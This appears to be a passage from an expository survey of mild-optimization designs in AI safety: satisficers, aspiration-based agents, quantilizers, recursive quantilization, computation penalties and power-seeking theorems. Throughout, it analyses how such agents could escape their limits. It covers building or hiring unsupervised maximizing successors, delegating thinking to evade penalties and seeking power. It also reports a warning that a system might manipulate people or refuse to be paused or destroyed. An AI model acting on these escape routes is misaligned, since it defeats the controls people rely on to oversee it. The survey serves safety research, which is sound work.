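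Requiring the expected score to fall within a band also fails to rule out extreme plans, because the agent can lower a plan's expected score by sometimes doing nothing. Suppose the car painter wants an expected score between 7.5 and 8.5. It could spray on two coats, which scores 8. It could also seize the paint works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the car alone, which also averages 8. Building a maximizer with probability 0.8 and otherwise doing nothing would have the same average if the maximizer were certain to score 10. Armstrong concludes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

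One commenter suggests limiting the variance of the score as well as its average. This would exclude the random mixture, whose scores are either 10 or 0. But the painter could still seize the works and then do a mediocre job that always scores 8.

Band-seeking agents also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose an agent wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a videotape would show whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already in that range, it should not watch the tape. If its confidence is 0.3, Armstrong suggests that it might get an unreliable person to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, hoping to move into the range. The agent can't expect evidence to shift its belief in a chosen direction on average, but it can choose sources that make a shift into the range more likely.

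### Aspiration-based designs

Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, began a series of posts on agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations, instead of quantities to maximize. The posts come from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In the simplest version, the agent has to make its expected total score equal a given number. It works as follows:

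1. For each situation and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. Choose one action that can meet the target or fall short of it, and another that can meet or exceed it. Randomize between them so that the average equals the target.
3. After acting, set a new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible.

These steps let Sally play correctly without rewriting her decision rule. Before the toss, her expected prize can be anything from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she wins, the range becomes 9 to 10 and her target moves to 10, so she refuses the first prize. If she loses, her target becomes 8. With an initial target of 8.75, her target after a win would be 9.5, and she would toss a coin to choose between the two prizes.

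*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several measures. The goal is a region in which the expected totals must fall. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. With d measures, the algorithm calculates the results of d + 1 reference policies and works within the region they span, which is a triangle for two measures. At every step, it chooses new target regions whose average stays inside the old one. If the initial goal overlaps the reference region, the final expected totals provably meet the goal.

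The work of preparing for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so planning for an aspiration is not fundamentally harder than planning to maximize. But the agent needs a correct model of its environment, which must be finite and never allow a return to an earlier situation. Kosoy's quantilal policies also require a known process, but they allow an agent to revisit states.

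The guarantee is about averages, so Armstrong's mixtures are still possible. The shopper could buy 20 pieces of fruit half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent meant to restore Earth's pre-industrial average temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Unlike a maximizer, though, an aspiration-based agent usually has many ways to meet its goal, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to favour cautious actions.

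Simple criteria for caution can fail. Suppose an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of the range that is still possible, it harvests the maximum on each of the first two days to get that target down quickly. If it instead tries to avoid large changes on any one day, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest the maximum on the last two. Under both criteria the agent looks only one step ahead, so the project has also explored measures that account for later actions.

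The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent builds along the way. The agent may hire a maximizing helper and discard its surplus if doing so gives the right expected totals and no safety criterion excludes it. In 2024 the team treated a rule against causing other agents to maximize as outside the project's scope. Dima and colleagues point out that a system with an overall goal of maximizing something could use aspirations for its subtasks. Such a system would resemble Schmidtz's person who satisfices on small matters to optimize a whole life.

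According to its website, the project is looking for funding and more collaborators. Heitzig's later work uses an objective function again, but of a different kind. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that softly maximize a measure of how much power people have over their future. The paper argues from simple scenarios and a small grid-world experiment that this may be safer than maximizing a conventional reward. It also warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, or refuse to let them pause or destroy it, if doing so increased total human power. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, and calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

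## A quantilizer that could build a maximizer

A quantilizer, like a satisficer, may be able to build a maximizer, but the ratio bound limits the probability that it will. Supporters of the design argue that a quantilizer is therefore not indifferent between rewriting itself as a maximizer and staying as it is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) are less hopeful in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. They argue that a quantilizer has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. In their terms, quantilization probably does not "tile", or reproduce itself in its successors.

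Both claims can be true. The ratio bound limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer, but nothing in the design favours successors that quantilize.

### What kind of helper it builds

Suppose the car painter has a year of orders to fill and can build a helper. The table gives an invented base distribution and the results of quantilizing it.

| Plan | Score | Base distribution | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
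|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint every car by hand | 5 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Write a simple scheduling program | 6 | 4.4% | 40% | 0% |
| Build a quantilizing helper | 7 | 0.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Build a maximizing helper | 9 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |

With q = 0.01, the painter builds the maximizing helper 10% of the time. That is 100 times the base rate, which is the most the ratio bound allows. A maximizer would build it every time.

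The quantilizing helper gets 50% only because it scores 7. If it scored 5.5, the scheduling program would take its place and the painter would never build the helper. The rule depends on a plan's score and base probability, and how the helper decides affects these only through its results. As in Armstrong's argument about satisficers, a maximizer achieves at least as high an expected score as a milder agent with the same information and abilities, so the maximizing helper is the last to drop out as q shrinks.

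A successor that quantilizes may still be less mild than its builder. It might use a smaller q, since a smaller q gives a higher expected score and the builder would therefore rank that design higher. Or it might use its builder's output as its own base distribution. The ratio bounds then multiply, so two quantilizers with q = 0.01 can make an option 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original base distribution. A quantilizer that designs its successor can also raise the acceptable risk, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

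Taylor's guarantee covers the harm that successors do, because whatever a program does after the quantilizer writes it counts as a consequence of writing it. But the guarantee assumes that the program does the same harm whoever wrote it. People who build a powerful optimizer may watch it and switch it off when it misbehaves. If the quantilizer builds one as people do but doesn't supervise it, the harm can exceed a bound estimated from optimizers that people built and supervised.

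### How often people build optimizers

Suppose the base distribution builds a maximizer once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer builds one at most once in 10,000 decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that it builds at least one is at most

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

Without independence the limit is 10%, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Both figures hold only if the base rate stays at or below one in a million in every situation the agent reaches. They also leave out maximizers that the agent builds over several decisions, each harmless by itself. Even one success matters because the maximizer may keep running.

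The next table varies the base rate. All the figures are upper limits, which the quantilizer reaches only if building a maximizer is always among its top-scoring options.

| Base rate per decision | q = 0.1, one decision | q = 0.1, 1,000 decisions | q = 0.01, one decision | q = 0.01, 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
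| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | no limit | no limit |

Which row applies depends on the task, because people build optimizers when that is the easy way to finish it. Hardly anyone builds an optimizer to paint one car. Someone planning routes for 500 delivery vans will usually run a program that searches for the shortest ones, because working them out by hand is slower and gives worse routes. Someone with enough skill who wanted to save effort might eventually build a general AI system to do the rest of the work.

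Most of the optimizers that people build are narrow and harmless, like the route planner. The risk depends on how often people build ones that could do serious damage. That rate is surely much lower, but it will rise as such systems become easier to build. An imitation of ordinary office workers will almost never build a capable agent if that takes a team of specialists a year, but it may do so often if that takes one command. The same q then gives much less protection.

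An operator could estimate how often the base distribution produces plans that build a dangerous optimizer by drawing plans from it without carrying them out. If none of N plans builds one, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To keep the risk over 1,000 decisions under 1% with q = 0.01, the rate has to be below one in ten million, which would take 30 million samples with no dangerous plans to establish. Someone would also have to check each plan for hidden optimizers.

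### An optimizer with a few bits of output

In the forum post "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", itaibn0 argued that quantilizing is no safer than an older idea, limiting how much an AI can output. The forum's *Quantilization* index dates the post to 16 November 2021. The post claims that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can use only strategies it can specify in n bits. Either system may need c extra bits to match the other, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

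One half of the proof shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer. It assumes that the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, giving any strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2^−(n+c). Choosing each bit of a program by a coin toss has this effect if every program marks its own end. The best n-bit strategy therefore has at least that probability. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution, so everything it keeps scores at least as high as that strategy.

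The other half shows that the limited optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer:

1. A short program with a pseudo-random number generator can list strategies as if it were drawing them from the base distribution.
2. On average, one strategy in 2^n on this list belongs to the top fraction 2^−n. The chance that none of the first 10·2^n does is about e^−10, or 0.005%.
3. Call the position of the first such strategy m. Writing m down therefore almost always takes at most n + 3.3 bits.
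4. The generator and the instruction "carry out strategy number m" add a fixed number of bits.
5. An optimizer with n + c bits of output can therefore specify this strategy, which is equivalent to a draw from the quantilizer. If a better one fits in the same number of bits, the optimizer chooses that instead.

Both halves of the equivalence require that a short program can specify a strategy in the agent's world. An agent that controls only a robot's limbs can still meet this condition by walking to a computer, typing in the program and attaching whatever equipment it needs. So the equivalence already assumes that the agent can build a machine and hand the task to it.

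Itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were generally dissatisfied with that approach.

This conclusion is fairly convincing if the base distribution is a broad one over programs, because nearly all random programs are useless. Suppose that the shortest program that does a useful job takes 300 bits and that a maximizer, which would score even higher, takes 200. Finding the useful program requires a q of about 2^−300. The maximizer's base probability is 2^−200, which is far larger than q, so the quantilizer always runs the maximizer or something that scores at least as high. Any q small enough to get useful work from this base distribution therefore gives no protection.

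Human behaviour is a very different base. Suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their behaviour makes coffee every time with only two bits of selection. It is roughly like a perfect optimizer that can output only two bits, which choose among four samples of what people do. Two bits are too few to describe a maximizer, so they can select one only if a person in the sample has already built it.

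For a human base, the n bits therefore count selection on top of what people already do. If people build a maximizer once in a million decisions, singling that option out takes about 19.9 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 supplies only 6.6, and because the other 13.3 are missing, the chance stays at one in 10,000. The constant c also matters, because the generator and instructions might take hundreds of bits, and for a human base they would have to include a program that imitates people. We can therefore infer little from an equivalence "up to a constant" about a quantilizer that applies fewer than seven bits. Itaibn0's argument is strong against extreme settings of q over a broad base, but much weaker against moderate settings over a human one.

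### Quantilizers that choose the next quantilizer

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that someone has reason to trust. In 2018, Abram Demski suggested that a system could learn one from human feedback. But learning is a search, and a hard search may find a distribution that only appears safe. Demski therefore proposed quantilizing that search too, which requires another trusted base distribution, and so on for any number of levels. He called this recursive quantilization.

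Demski (2020), in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, gives a more detailed version. The options are question-answering systems, and the ideal procedure works as follows:

1. People supply a base distribution over these systems that they believe is safe, and a score for judging them.
2. A quantilizer applies the score to the base distribution, which produces a new distribution over systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems independently from the new distribution. It asks one for a better score and the other for a safe base distribution.
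4. It quantilizes again with those two answers, and repeats until another round changes nothing.

The outer procedure quantilizes in every round, so the design doesn't depend on each system choosing to preserve quantilization. But q still has to be set, and Demski has no better suggestion than keeping it fixed or asking a third system for it. If a system chooses q, the tiling objection applies again, because nothing ensures that the system will choose a moderate value.

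The procedure has some safeguards against bad systems. Each system is scored by another that the procedure drew independently, so none judges itself. The first round applies human feedback literally, so people can rule out behaviour they have seen and disliked, while systems in later rounds can infer what people meant. A practical version would have to add feedback as it runs, and Demski warns that a partly improved system might then ignore people where it is sure they are wrong.

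The main difficulty is that the risk accumulates. If a fraction c of the base distribution is catastrophic, one round of quantilizing has a risk of at most c/q. In the simplest case, where each round's output is the next round's base, the upper bound after k rounds is c/q^k. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, this bound reaches 100% after six rounds. Demski sketches a possible solution in which each round gets better at recognizing catastrophes and so makes them rarer. If the first round had a risk of one in 100,000 and the risk halved each round after that, the total would never exceed one in 50,000. But he does not see how to show that the risk would fall quickly enough.

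Random errors can also spread. If the procedure draws a system that proposes a poor score, the next round uses that score to choose more systems, which propose the scores after that. Demski suspects that many systems have values that are coherent but wrong, and that each could settle into its own equilibrium. Suppose one system in 10,000 is coherent but wrong, and only one in a million fits the human feedback well, so q has to be one in a million. The upper limit on the probability of drawing a coherent but wrong system, c/q, is then 100, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

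People would also find it hard to give feedback at the higher levels. They can judge a plan, but recursive quantilization may require them to judge a distribution over distributions over plans. By the end of the 2020 post, Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point for this project.

### Charging an agent for its thinking

Another approach keeps the maximizer and changes what it maximizes. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, points out that an agent's thinking runs on physical hardware, so its score can include a penalty for the computation it uses. The agent then stops when more thought would add less to its score than the penalty would subtract, like Schmidtz's optimizer who accounts for the effort of searching.

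Kinniment illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is b, another one raises it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. With a ticket price of p, the player should therefore stop once

b > 1 − √(2p).

At a price of 0.02, this means stopping at the first ticket above 0.8. The player maximizes the total payoff, but the ticket they stop at is a random draw from the top fifth, as it would be for a 0.2-quantilizer. At a price of 0.0002, the draw is from the top fiftieth. Developers can already penalize computation in simple cases. For example, Alex Graves's adaptive computation time trains a neural network to decide when to stop computing and penalizes it for taking longer.

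An agent can avoid the penalty for thinking by delegating the thinking to something else, such as a successor that isn't penalized. This loophole is hard to close, because the penalty should cover thinking that the agent delegates but not everything that people think in future. Kinniment hopes that even an imperfect penalty will give some protection, since an agent that stops at the first good-enough option will often stop before it considers delegating.

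The ticket machine shows how much protection this might give. Suppose one draw in 1,000 offers an escape instead of a ticket, and that the player takes it. At a price of 0.02, the player makes about five draws per decision and finds the escape in about 0.5% of decisions. The chance of having escaped reaches 50% after about 140 decisions. As Kinniment points out, a constant chance of escape becomes a near certainty over time, and an agent that has escaped the charge goes back to full maximizing. A partial escape can also make a full one more likely. If it cuts the price by a factor of 100, to 0.0002, the player makes about 50 draws per decision and finds the full escape in nearly 5% of decisions. Kinniment warns that this could make the change from mild to maximizing behaviour sudden and hard to predict.

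These figures assume that the agent does not expect to find an escape. Suppose it knows that one draw in 1,000 offers an escape worth 100, compared with at most 1 for a ticket. The chance of an escape makes each draw worth about 0.1 more, which is five times the charge, so the agent should keep drawing until it finds one. The charge protects against escapes that the agent hasn't thought of or that are worth little. A 0.2-quantilizer over the same draws would take the escape at most 0.5% of the time, regardless of how much it was worth or how well the agent understood it.

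Penalising computation will probably also favour plans that are simple to execute, because it is hard to separate deciding on a plan from carrying it out. It might also lead an agent to switch itself off when more work on a task would gain less than the penalty. Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness, but is weakly to moderately positive about the general direction.

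### Counting the goals that favour power

Even a mild agent that never builds a maximizer might gather power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a theorem about power-seeking that applies well beyond maximizers. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer dies under the two assignments that give death the highest score and survives under the other four.

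The theorem generalizes this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. Suppose that every goal that makes the procedure favour A has n different rearrangements that make it favour B, and that no two of these goals share any of those rearrangements. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, because each goal favouring A comes with n of its own that favour B. In Pac-Man, n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli associate power with keeping many outcomes within reach, so they count surviving as a simple form of seeking power.

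In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so a maximizer would leave under most ways of scoring the final screen. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room, so changing its goal cannot redirect it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will usually be more retargetable.

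They extend the result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. A quantilizer's choices also depend on its base distribution, and a calculation for Pac-Man shows how much this matters.

| Base distribution | q | Assignments (of 6) that favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| Death, cherry and apple equally likely | 0.5 | 4 |
| Death 98%, cherry 1%, apple 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
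| Death 98%, cherry 1%, apple 1% | 0.01 | 4 |

With a uniform base distribution, a quantilizer has the same tendency to seek power as a maximizer. If actions drawn from the base distribution almost always lead to death, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 survives at most 4% of the time, even when death has the lowest score. With q = 0.01, the full tendency returns. A base distribution in which power-seeking is rare can therefore keep a quantilizer from seeking power, but only while q is moderate. The same is true of building powerful helpers. A helper that makes many new outcomes reachable will score well for many different goals, so the quantilizer relies on such plans being rare in its base distribution.

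The main objection to the theorem is that it counts possible goals instead of likely ones. Developers do not choose among rearrangements at random. If they give death the highest score 90% of the time, the maximizer dies 90% of the time, although four of the six assignments favour survival. Swapping the car painter's scores for "one pink car" and "a seized paint works" adds another goal to the count, but no customer would order it. The count is more informative about mistakes, because a badly specified or badly learned goal may resemble a random one more than a carefully chosen goal does. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their concern doesn't apply, for example, to systems that share human interests or that nobody can retarget.

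A designer can also make the choice depend on something other than the score. For example, Heitzig's aspiration-based agents could choose, among the plans that meet their goals, the ones that give them the least power. Measuring power is hard, since even counting the states an agent could reach may take too much computation, but approximations may be good enough. A designer could use the same measure for a quantilizer, deleting from the base distribution every plan that exceeds some limit on power, including plans to build a powerful helper, and rescaling the rest. The ratio bound would still apply to any dangerous plan that the measure missed, so the quantilizer would choose that plan with at most 1/q times its rescaled probability.
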